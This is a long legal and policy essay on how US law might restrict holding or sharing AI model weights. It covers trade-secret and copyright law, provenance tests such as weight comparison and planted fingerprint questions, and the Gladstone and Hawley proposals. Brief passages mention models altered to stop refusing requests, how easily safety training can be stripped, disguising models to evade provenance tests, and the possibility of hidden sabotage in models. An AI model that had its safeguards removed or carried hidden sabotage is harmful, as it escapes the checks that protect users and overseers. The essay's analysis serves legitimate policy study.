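The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 is the American law that comes closest to a possession offense for weights. Its two main offenses are in section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code, which covers ordinary commercial theft, and section 1831, which covers theft for the benefit of a foreign government.

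| | Section 1832 | Section 1831 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Intends to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner | Intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one |
| Maximum for a person | 10 years in prison and a fine | 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million |
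| Maximum for an organization | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Both sections make it a crime to steal a trade secret, or to copy, download, upload, alter or send one without authorization. They also make it a crime to receive, buy or possess one, but only if the accused knows it was stolen or obtained without authorization.

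The prosecutor must show that the weights are a trade secret. This means the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret, and the weights have economic value because competitors don't generally know them and can't readily get them by proper means. A commercial model that runs only on its developer's guarded servers should qualify easily. Section 1832 also requires a link to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which such a model would have.

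The value of a secret includes the research costs that the thief avoided, so fines for organizations can be very large. A company that knowingly used a stolen model worth $300 million to it could be fined up to $900 million.

Purpose matters most for private individuals. Suppose Inês, the translator in Porto, moves to Boston and accepts a stolen model from a friend who tells her where it came from. If she keeps it out of curiosity, she has the required knowledge but probably does not intend to benefit anyone economically, so section 1832 would not cover her. If she uses it for paid translations instead of subscribing to the owner's service, the prosecutor has a much better case.

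### After the secret is out

Even a case against the leaker would have been difficult. Meta had given the weights to an unknown number of outside researchers, and a defense lawyer could have quoted the senators' complaint about minimal protections to argue that its security measures weren't reasonable. Prosecutors could have replied that Meta vetted applicants and imposed conditions on them. They would also have needed to prove that the leaker intended somebody to benefit economically, which is not obvious when a person gives a file away.

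People who downloaded LLaMA a month later would have had a stronger defense, because by then it was hardly a secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered a DVD-unlocking program containing information that its owners claimed as a trade secret. Many people had already posted the program online. The court found that the secret had probably been lost before the owners went to court, so it lifted an order barring one of the posters, Andrew Bunner, from publishing the program. It added that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret.

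That was a civil case under state law, and no court appears to have applied the reasoning to model weights. A federal prosecutor might argue that downloading a stolen file isn't a "proper means" of getting it. But the weights must also not be generally known to competitors, which is hard to claim about a file on thousands of computers. The person who first uploaded the file would still be guilty, because it was secret at the time, but someone who downloaded it once it was everywhere probably would not be. The offense therefore covers fewer and fewer people as the model spreads, which is the opposite of what a safety law should do.

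But in *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors charging attempt or conspiracy needn't prove that a real trade secret existed. The defendants had allegedly tried to buy the technology for a cancer drug from an undercover FBI agent. By the same reasoning, someone who paid for the rest of numbat, believing it was stolen from Anthropic and planning to profit from it, could be guilty of attempt even if it turned out to be fake.

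A court can order someone convicted under the Act to forfeit the stolen material, and can have it destroyed. The owner can also sue people who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired the secret improperly. Both remedies apply to one defendant at a time, which is reasonable if a rival company has the only other copy, but not if a thousand unidentified people have copies.

### What copyright adds

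Copyright notices are quicker than trade-secret cases because no judge has to approve them. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host generally avoids liability for what its users post if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. If the user objects, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the material unless the owner goes to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Notices don't remove private copies. American copyright law makes some deliberate copying a crime, such as copying for commercial gain, but does not punish someone just for having an infringing copy.

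It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, and no American court appears to have decided the question. One argument for protection is that the legal definition of a computer program is broad and could include numbers that a computer uses to produce a result. Another is that developers make creative choices about the training data and the design of the model. The argument against is that an algorithm calculated the numbers because they worked, whereas copyright requires a human author and doesn't protect methods or systems. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone directories, that effort alone does not earn copyright, so the hundreds of millions of dollars a developer spends on training wouldn't help. The developer would need to find some human expression in the weights themselves, which seems difficult.

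Meta's notice identified the protected work only as LLaMA, with a link to the announcement, and didn't specify whether the company claimed copyright in the weights. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a Business Insider report that Meta was using copyright to protect its model while arguing against it for everyone else. Several writers, including the novelist Michael Chabon, argued that LLaMA was an unauthorized derivative of their books. Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that a judge dismissed that claim in November 2023. The dismissal did not establish that Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

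### Weights that nobody stole

All these laws depend on someone taking or copying a model against its owner's wishes. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, they aren't a trade secret, and people who follow the licence don't infringe copyright. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of Kimi K3, for which it claims "frontier-level performance" in some areas, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Under an exclusive development agreement, the weights of a model like this from a non-member state would be among the most important unauthorized weights, but theft law wouldn't cover them.

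Trade-secret law could protect a developer who broke the agreement. If an American company secretly trained a prohibited model and kept it on its own servers, the weights might well qualify as its trade secret. An employee who gave a copy to American officials in confidence, solely to report a suspected crime, would have immunity under the Economic Espionage Act. That immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials and to lawyers, so an employee who gave a copy directly to an international inspector might not have it.

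Developers can't easily take back what they have published either. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only torrent archive that keeps open models available after their hosts remove them. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy in the archive. At the end of November 2026 it listed 33 items totalling about 936 GB, 30 of them versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Somebody had altered 23 of the 33 to stop them refusing requests. The original pages were all still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so for now the archive is only a backup.

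Many Qwen models have the Apache 2.0 license, which is irrevocable. If Alibaba stopped offering them under that license, by choice or on its government's orders, people who already had the models could keep sharing them. A member state that wanted to stop its residents from sharing them would need an offense that applied whether or not the developer had consented.

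## Proving that a file is a prohibited model

A prosecutor who charges someone with holding unauthorized weights has to prove that the law covers the file. This is hard if the law uses a training compute threshold, such as the 10^24 FLOP in Miotti's draft treaty, because nothing in a model file shows how much computation was used to train the model.

### What a file reveals about training

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so an expert who knew the number of weights and the number of tokens could estimate the total number of operations. The weights are easy to count. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that a common type of model file begins with a header listing the name, number format and dimensions of every block of weights. The header also shows much of the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers.

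A model file shows how many weights the model has, but not how many tokens it was trained on. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with 7 billion weights each and saved copies after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The last copy of each model took 180 times as much computation to train as the first, but has the same number of weights.

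Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral's customer, could be on either side of Miotti's threshold. It has 70 billion weights and descends from Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. That training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under the threshold. If Mistral then trained it on another 400 billion tokens, the total is just over. Only Mistral knows how much training it added, and a court would also have to decide whether Meta's computation counts towards the total for Mistral's model.

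Size is better evidence of training computation for larger models. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token crosses 10^24 FLOP after only 167 billion tokens, and few developers would build such an expensive model and train it on fewer. But many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so training them takes less computation. An expert could also argue from a model's capabilities that training it must have taken a lot of computation, but that argument gets weaker as training methods improve.

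Developers' records would settle whether a file is a prohibited model if prosecutors could get them and trust them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found that outsiders often have to combine papers, model descriptions, code and training scripts to learn which other models went into a model. Some of these connections were unknown even to the people who had built it. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent model. A developer outside the agreement has no duty to open its logs, and one who broke the agreement has a reason to falsify them.

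It would make more sense to establish once, for each model, how much computation was used to train it, perhaps with evidence from a whistleblower or records of chip use. At each trial, prosecutors would then only have to show that the seized file is that model or was derived from it.

### Exact copies

The simplest way to prove that a file is a prohibited model is to compare its hash with the hash of a known copy. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. If two files have the same hash under a good formula, they are almost certainly identical. Hosts already use lists of hashes to find known images of child abuse.

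A hash cannot identify altered copies of a model, because changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Quantizing the model or saving it in another format also changes the hash. The untouched download on Inês's drive would match a published hash, but her fine-tuned and quantized version would not.

### Comparing the weights

To identify altered copies, investigators need a provenance test, which looks for signs that one model was derived from another. If they have both files, they can compare the weights. Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually changes them only slightly.

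Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from each large block, using the same positions for any two models of the same shape. It then scores how closely the samples agree, where 1 means they match apart from overall size and 0 means no relation. A 4-bit copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection, because it downloads only a small part of the file.

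In a test on 15 models from Hugging Face, each compared with 8 possible parents, the tool identified all 13 true parents and wrongly matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 107.

Zhu and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. Each layer of a model contains thousands of internal units, and their test works as follows:

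1. Pair each unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second, comparing either their weights or how they respond to the same text.
2. Check the numbering. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In a separately trained model the pairs look random.
3. Calculate how often two unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance, and combine the results for all layers.

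The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models. For these pairs, the probability of so close a match by chance was below about 10^-307, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu descends from Llama 2.

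The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the models were trained, and somebody who deliberately disguised a model could violate those assumptions. Zhu and colleagues' second version handles some disguises but doesn't give exact probabilities. Heavy fine-tuning can also make a model harder to identify. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based scores dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while a measure based on the models' internal computation stayed close to 1.

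*modelDNA* can also work out how a merged model was made. Merging usually means averaging the parents' weights in some proportion, so the tool searches for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

Distilled models are out of reach for all these methods, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a test that separates fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled models, which it counts as unrelated. (Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller.)

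*Training Leaves Traces* also acknowledges that its test can't tell which of two related models came first, which could matter a great deal in court. Suppose a government banned Miqu. Every lawful fine-tune of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 would probably test as related to Miqu, because they share a parent. The prosecutor would need to show that the defendant's file came from Miqu itself, for instance because it is closer to Miqu than to Llama 2. That comparison is sometimes inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool declares a tie when a model matches two closely related parents about equally well.

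### Planting a fingerprint before release

Developers can make their models easier to recognize by training them, before release, to give a particular answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question can later ask a suspect model and check whether it gives that answer. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier schemes. One uses eight questions made of random characters, all with the same answer. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly odd answers. For example, the model would reply "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany.

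How well these fingerprints last depends on the scheme. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its fingerprints survived quantization almost perfectly and produced no false positives, but weakened as the researchers merged in more of a clean model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its fingerprinted models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning. In *KinGuard* (2026), fingerprints from some older schemes disappeared after fine-tuning or merging, while those from the paper's own scheme survived. Researchers tend to report good results for their own schemes, so a court should want independent tests.

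The exclusive developer could fingerprint its own models to help trace stolen copies. A developer who is breaking the agreement is unlikely to do the same for investigators, and models published before the agreement may not have fingerprints. A fingerprint's secret questions are also hard to reuse, because other holders can learn them once a prosecutor reveals them in open court.

### Asking the suspect questions

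Investigators may not have a copy of the suspect model, for example when a company runs it on its own servers and sells access, but they can still send it prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible parent up to 3,000 short, random pieces of text and check how often both produce the same next token. They avoid text with an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete it in the same way. They also compare the suspect model with unrelated control models, and conclude that it descends from the possible parent only if its output matches that model's significantly more often than it matches any control's.

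On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the parent models the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents. Asking the models more questions produced more false positives, because with more data the test began to detect weaker similarities unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models may give similar answers because they were trained on similar textbooks.

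*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a model shares with its suspected parent, much as a teacher might catch two students copying. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions, selected from 3,000, that the parent confidently gets wrong whatever the order of the options, with mistakes that an unrelated model rarely makes. In one demonstration, a fine-tuned version of the parent gave the same answer as the parent to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model from the same company matched it on 10.

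The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. It identified 87.8% of the related pairs when the cut-off was set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. That figure covers fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models together, so it is unclear how many distilled models the test would miss. Nikolić and colleagues' test identified only 19.4% on the same pairs, but part of the gap came from differences in how the researchers formatted the questions. When they used the same format throughout, Stemma identified 89.8% and the best competing test 81.6%.

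Like Nikolić and colleagues, they assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. The table shows roughly which altered models each kind of test can identify.

| Test | What investigators need | Fine-tuned | Merged | Quantized | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The file and a published hash | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing weights | The file and data from the parent's weights | Usually | Usually | Yes | No |
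| Planted fingerprint | The developer's secret questions | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Usually | Unclear |
| Comparing answers | Access to both models | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |

### Searching a million models

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false matches than true ones in a search of a large repository. Suppose a repository holds a million models and 1,000 of them descend from a prohibited one. At Stemma's reported rates, the test would catch 878 of the 1,000. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 models. About 92% of the flagged models would be false positives.

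False matches become more common if the authorities are looking for more than one model. Suppose they compared every file with 50 prohibited models, the low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate for models above 10^24 FLOP. If the errors were independent, an innocent file would have a 39% chance of at least one false match, and nearly 400,000 files would be wrongly flagged. In reality, many of the errors would fall on the same files, so the number would be lower, but probably still far too high. Nikolić and colleagues point out that testers can correct for multiple comparisons by demanding stronger evidence for each match, though the test will then miss more real descendants.

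The 1% rate is uncertain because it represents about seven mistakes in 672 unrelated pairs, and real repositories may contain kinds of models that those pairs did not. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so the actual number of mistakes could be larger.

The same test is much more useful when investigators already have a suspect. If other evidence, such as a download log, puts the chance that a file is prohibited at 50%, a positive result raises it to almost 99%. Investigators could therefore reasonably use answers to decide which files to examine, and then compare weights before accusing anybody. Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

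A criminal court would also need a laboratory that both sides could trust to run the test. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. In a prosecution, the defense would need access to the reference model, which could mean giving a defense expert a copy of a prohibited file.

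### Eighty-five percent of a virus

Even a perfect test of ancestry would not show when a derivative has changed so much that the ban should no longer apply. Congress faced a similar question with smallpox in 2004, when it passed Section 175c of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section makes it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to knowingly possess, make, transfer or use variola, the virus that causes smallpox, without authority from the health secretary. The definition covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, as well as any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that "contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of either form of the virus.

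The percentage soon worried researchers because vaccinia, the close relative of variola used to make smallpox vaccine, might be more than 85% similar to variola by one way of counting. Scientists disagreed on how to count. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the section because it thought genetic similarity alone could not meaningfully define a dangerous virus.

The government kept the law and interpreted it narrowly. The Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that a derivative has to be something people made from variola or its components, so a natural relative is lawful however similar it is. The opinion relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

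A law on weights could combine ancestry and similarity in the same way. For ancestry, it could borrow the working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), under which a model is derived if it was made by further training, quantizing or merging another model's weights. Using the same architecture or code is not enough.

Similarity is harder to define. Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so a count of identical weights could be near zero for a model that is almost the same. A score like the one in *modelDNA* avoids this problem, but there is no obvious reason to set the threshold at 0.85 rather than 0.5 or 0.95. A merged model that is 40% prohibited might be harmless or nearly as capable as its prohibited parent.

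The main problem with any percentage threshold is that it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Removing a model's safety training can take a very small change to the weights, which would leave the model well above the threshold but much more dangerous. A distilled model could have most of its teacher's abilities and none of its weights. The smallpox statute handles the equivalent problem by covering any virus that can cause the disease, whatever its ancestry. A similar AI law would ban any model with a specified dangerous ability, but an ordinary holder could hardly test for that.

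American drug law offers another approach. The Department of Justice opinion cites a case in which a court accepted a definition of a drug's "derivative" as a substance that somebody prepared from the drug, that chemically resembles it, and that has some of the same adverse effects. Applied to weights, the third condition would exempt a descendant that had lost the abilities that made its parent dangerous. Inês's translation model probably kept most of those abilities despite its training on twenty years of manuals, in which case it wouldn't be exempt.

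### A published list or a threshold

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by publishing a list of prohibited models. The section next to the smallpox law already takes this approach, restricting possession of "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that federal regulations list by name. Monkeypox is on the list, so researchers who work with it don't have to estimate what percentage of its genes it shares with variola.

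A similar list for models would spare prosecutors from proving training computation in every trial. The agency that kept the list would investigate each model once, and developers and holders would need a way to challenge its decision. A list would also give people like Inês a fair chance to obey the law, because they could look up a model's name without knowing how many tokens a foreign company used to train it.

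A file's name wouldn't be enough to prove that it is a prohibited model, because people rename models and many derivatives have names that don't mention the parent. The agency could publish hashes for identifying exact copies and reference samples for identifying altered ones. A *modelDNA* fingerprint, for example, is only about 1.5 MB and can't run as a model, so hosts could check their files without holding the prohibited weights. The agency would need access to the weights to make the fingerprint, which is easy for a published model but not for one that a developer is hiding.

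A list of prohibited models can only include models that somebody has found. Until the agency added a new model, people could hold and share it legally. Listing a model could also advertise it to people looking for a dangerous one. A threshold covers new models immediately, including secret ones, but few people besides the developer can tell whether a model exceeds it.

The law could therefore apply a computation threshold to developers, who know how much they used, and a list of prohibited models to everyone else. An emergency procedure could let the agency list a model within a day or two of its release, with a grace period for people who had already downloaded it.

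## The Gladstone plan and the Hawley bill, two American proposals for prison terms

Two American proposals, neither of which became law, would have imposed prison terms for offenses involving AI models that had not been stolen. The Gladstone plan of February 2024 would have punished developers for publishing the weights of certain models, chosen by how much computation was used to train them. The Hawley bill, introduced in the Senate in January 2025, would have punished people for bringing Chinese models into the United States.

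### A licence to train, and prison for publishing

In November 2022, the State Department commissioned the first proposal from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes export controls first, then a new American regulator, and finally international law. It is based on conversations with more than 200 officials, experts and people at AI companies. A disclaimer at the front attributes the views to the authors rather than the department.

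Harris and colleagues explain their choices in terms of an "AI breakout timeline", the time an outsider would need to match the best existing system by training one from scratch. Their example rules aim for 18 months, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the system to match. By an outside estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 450 H100s running at peak speed could perform in 18 months. If OpenAI published the weights, the outsider could download GPT-4 in an afternoon. This is presumably why the plan covers publication, although it is mostly about training.

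TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which drew on an advance copy of the Gladstone plan, reports that the plan calls on the authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences. Violations could possibly lead to jail, though TIME gives no maximum term. The plan's recommendation to restrict training is firmer. Congress would make it illegal to train a model using more than a certain amount of computation, and developers would need permission to train or deploy any model above a lower limit.

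*On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a commentary on the plan, describes an example scheme that sorts models into four tiers. In the table, the rules on publishing weights in the first three tiers are partly Mowshowitz's inference. The computation figures for the three open-weight models are estimates based on the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

| Tier | Training computation | Rule | A model in this range |
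|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | Developers may publish weights | Smallest LLaMA (4.2 × 10^22) |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Unclear where publication becomes illegal | Largest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^23) |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Developers may not publish weights | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) |
| 4 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may train the model | GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) |

Tier 3 starts at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for their consortium. Developers of Tier 2 models would also have to test them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and a score of 70% would move a model up to Tier 3. The largest Llama 2 scored 68.9%, so it would have stayed in Tier 2. Six months after the plan came out, Alibaba published a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights that scored around 74%. That model runs on an ordinary laptop, and the MMLU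 rule would have put it in the same tier as DeepSeek-V3.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, writing as one of the plan's authors, replied that all these numbers are examples and that the regulator would choose its own. The accounts also differ on the example cap. TIME puts it just above the computation used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but by the estimate Mowshowitz cites, GPT-4 had already exceeded it.

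### Who could go to prison under the Gladstone plan

The regulator would be a new federal agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and issue licences. Mowshowitz's comments on the plan's list of felonies suggest that the list includes defying an order to stop and breaching "the conditions", presumably those of a licence. He thinks it is reasonable to make the first a felony but finds the second too vague. In an emergency the government could suspend licences or halt AI development generally, and companies could sue for their losses if this later proved unjustified.

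These offenses are aimed at developers. Neither the plan's executive summary nor the accounts by TIME and Mowshowitz mention an offense of downloading, holding or running a model. The summary proposes to settle who is to blame for accidents and weaponization "across all levels of the AI supply chain". That could cover someone who fine-tunes a model and does harm with it, but hardly someone like Inês, who only stores one. It is less clear what would happen to someone who re-uploads a developer's model after a takedown. They would be publishing weights, but a rule written for licensed developers might not apply to them.

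The plan's civil provisions would have put more pressure on developers by imposing a duty of care that includes safeguarding their weights and preventing unauthorized use. A developer who published a model could hardly meet that duty, since it could not control what others did with their copies. Mowshowitz reads the combination as a ban on open weights, even for developers willing to accept the liability.

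The plan would do little once weights are public. Edouard Harris, its lead author, told TIME that releasing a model is irreversible and that afterwards "all you can do is just take the damage." Mowshowitz thinks governments would try to do more. He argues that if powerful models spread, even ordinary risks would force regulators to control every device that can run one, or at least every device that can fine-tune one. He supports limits on training and release partly to avoid this. If he is right, a ban on publishing weights is an alternative to a ban on possessing them, but only as long as developers everywhere obey it.

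### Objections to the plan, and replies

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a cap on training. He had some sympathy for the worry about open models, but asked whether a ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive" and said that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid making the recommendation. They were persuaded to make it because anyone with the weights can easily and cheaply remove a model's safety training.

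The last part of the Gladstone plan addresses Allen's question about Europe. It would put the safeguards into international law and create an International AI Agency to verify them. But the plan would extend the American rules abroad only after setting them up at home, and other countries would have to agree to them, so in the meantime a developer could publish from Paris.

The proposal would have affected American companies almost immediately. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* pointed out that Meta was about to release Llama 3, which was likely to include an open GPT-4-level model. Mowshowitz, who agrees with much of the plan, thinks limits this low would gravely harm American competitiveness and drive development overseas, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He would set the threshold for restricting weights no lower than 10^25 FLOP, and more likely at 10^26, and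 wouldn't ban training below 10^27. Under those limits, DeepSeek-V3's weights could be published freely.

Other commenters on his post doubted that any limit on computation would work for long. Better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP, and a legal cap gives researchers another reason to look for them. The Gladstone plan recognizes part of this problem and suggests that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but it concedes that this might harm American industry and be infeasible.

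Another question is whether the danger justified prison terms in early 2024. Mowshowitz already shared most of the fears behind the plan, but he thinks its evidence would not have convinced an informed sceptic. For example, the plan quotes alarmed employees of AI companies without showing how many of the 200 people interviewed for it felt the same way.

### Washington decides to wait

NTIA's report on open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out in July 2024. President Biden had ordered it in 2023, so it was not a response to Gladstone, but it dealt with the same proposal. NTIA compared restricting weights, monitoring them and simply promoting openness. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor open models.

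NTIA accepted that limits on models trained on biological data might make it harder to design or obtain biological weapons, and that limits on advanced models might keep rival states from building on American work. But restrictions would also make it harder for outsiders to see how advanced models work. The agency proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict weights if the risks crossed them.

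The difficulty with this approach is that officials could act too late. If a model turned out to be dangerous six months after release, they could restrict later models but could not recall that one. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them effectively, and wanted to build that capacity. Harris and colleagues would act without waiting for the evidence because publication can't be undone, whereas NTIA would not give up the benefits of open models over a danger that nobody had yet shown. Both positions are reasonable, and which is better depends mainly on how much warning officials get from weaker models before a really dangerous one appears.

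Gladstone AI continued its campaign in June 2024 with a guide for Congress that urged stronger licensing, liability and whistleblower protections. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* recounts, and federal policy moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, praised open models as useful to startups, essential to academic research, and convenient for businesses with data too sensitive to send to an AI company. It called for "leading open models founded on American values".

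CNAS (2025), a think tank, describes a similar change in export policy, from restricting access to American AI to selling more of it abroad. According to a blog post by MindStudio, a software vendor, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants to protect the release of open weights and avoid firm computation thresholds. By that account, the administration rejects both the Gladstone plan's ban and its method of deciding which models to ban. But the policy was written with American models in mind, and by 2026 officials were arguing about whether to treat Chinese models differently.

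### Hawley's bill

Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025. Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model. Hawley had proposed no penalties when he questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, but this bill included severe ones. It would ban importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China and exporting American AI there. It would also stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions or investing in certain Chinese AI companies.

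The Hawley bill sets no computation threshold. It defines AI technology as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and AI as including any automated process that uses computation to determine outcomes or aid decisions. A Chinese rice cooker that adjusts its own cooking time might count. The drafting looks hurried in places. The list of forbidden hardware includes a "tenor processing unit", presumably a misspelling of tensor processing unit, a kind of AI chip.

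The 20-year prison term comes from section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of American export control law, and does not appear in the bill's own text. A person who wilfully breaks the import or export ban would face that section's criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. People who break the ban unknowingly would still face the section's civil penalty of up to $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Since open weights are free, the $300,000 limit would normally apply.

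### Would downloading DeepSeek be a crime?

Press reports said the Hawley bill would send people to prison for downloading DeepSeek. If Congress had passed it on the day Hawley introduced it, the import ban would have started 180 days later, on 28 July 2025. Inês, who now lives in Boston, downloaded R1 in January. Her brother Rui lives across the street and wants a copy in August.

If Rui downloads R1 from a server in China, he has probably imported it. Hawley took his definition of "export" from the export control act, where it includes electronic transmission, but left "importation" undefined. Rui's lawyer could argue that only physical goods can be imported. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the trade commission's power over imported "articles" did not cover digital files, in that case models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas. The argument is weaker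 here because the bill covers "technology or intellectual property", which is not limited to physical objects. The Secretary of Commerce would also have had to issue regulations on the bans, which could have settled whether a download counts as an import.

Rui could instead use an American host such as Hugging Face. If its servers are in Virginia, the file is already in the country before he downloads it. Whoever sent it there from China imported it, and Rui has only made a domestic copy. A prosecutor might accuse the host of aiding the import, but would have to show that the host meant to help someone break the law. Many American users get their models this way, so the press claim is doubtful for an ordinary download.

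To put Rui in prison, the prosecutor would also have to prove that he acted wilfully. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that acting wilfully normally means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful, but doesn't require knowing which law it breaks. If Rui had missed the news, he would have a defense to the criminal charge but not to the civil fine.

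Inês's case is much simpler because no clause forbids holding, running or altering a model, so she can keep R1 and fine-tune it on her translations. She can also copy it onto a drive and take it across the street to Rui, because nothing crosses the border. Sending him a link to DeepSeek's server would be riskier, since she might be helping him import the model. Taking the drive on holiday to Porto and bringing it back would be the riskiest, because that is importing in the ordinary sense.

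If she posts her fine-tuned version openly and someone in China downloads it, she may also have exported AI technology to China. American companies that publish their weights would have the same problem on a larger scale, so Hawley's bill could also have discouraged open publication in the United States, even though it was meant to help American AI compete.

The research ban, which has different penalties, would prohibit Americans, including permanent residents, from intentionally doing AI research in China or with a Chinese university, laboratory or company. It would also prohibit them from transferring "information relating to research" directly to or from such an organization. If Inês is a permanent resident, she might violate the ban by emailing DeepSeek's engineers about a flaw in R1, or even by downloading a technical report from the company's site. The clause has no exception for published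 work, which raises free-speech problems that American courts have already faced in cases about encryption software.

An individual who broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $1 million and lose any federal license, contract, grant or public benefit. An organization could be fined up to $100 million. The government could also sue for a civil fine of the same size and for three times the damage it suffered. The offense would carry no prison term but would join the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a noncitizen such as Inês could be deported for her email.

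### Hawley's reasons and the bill's fate

Hawley's case for these measures is mainly economic. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he argues that American economic superiority means "cutting China off from American ingenuity". That argument supports the export, research and investment bans, but not the import ban, which cuts Americans off from Chinese work they could otherwise study and use for free.

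The announcement also calls DeepSeek a "data-harvesting" model. That is a reasonable worry about the company's app, which sends users' questions to its servers, but not about weights that Inês runs on her own machine. An import ban could make sense if Chinese models contained hidden sabotage, or if they were dangerous in anyone's hands. A bill based on either worry would need a way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, but Hawley's bill treats them all alike.

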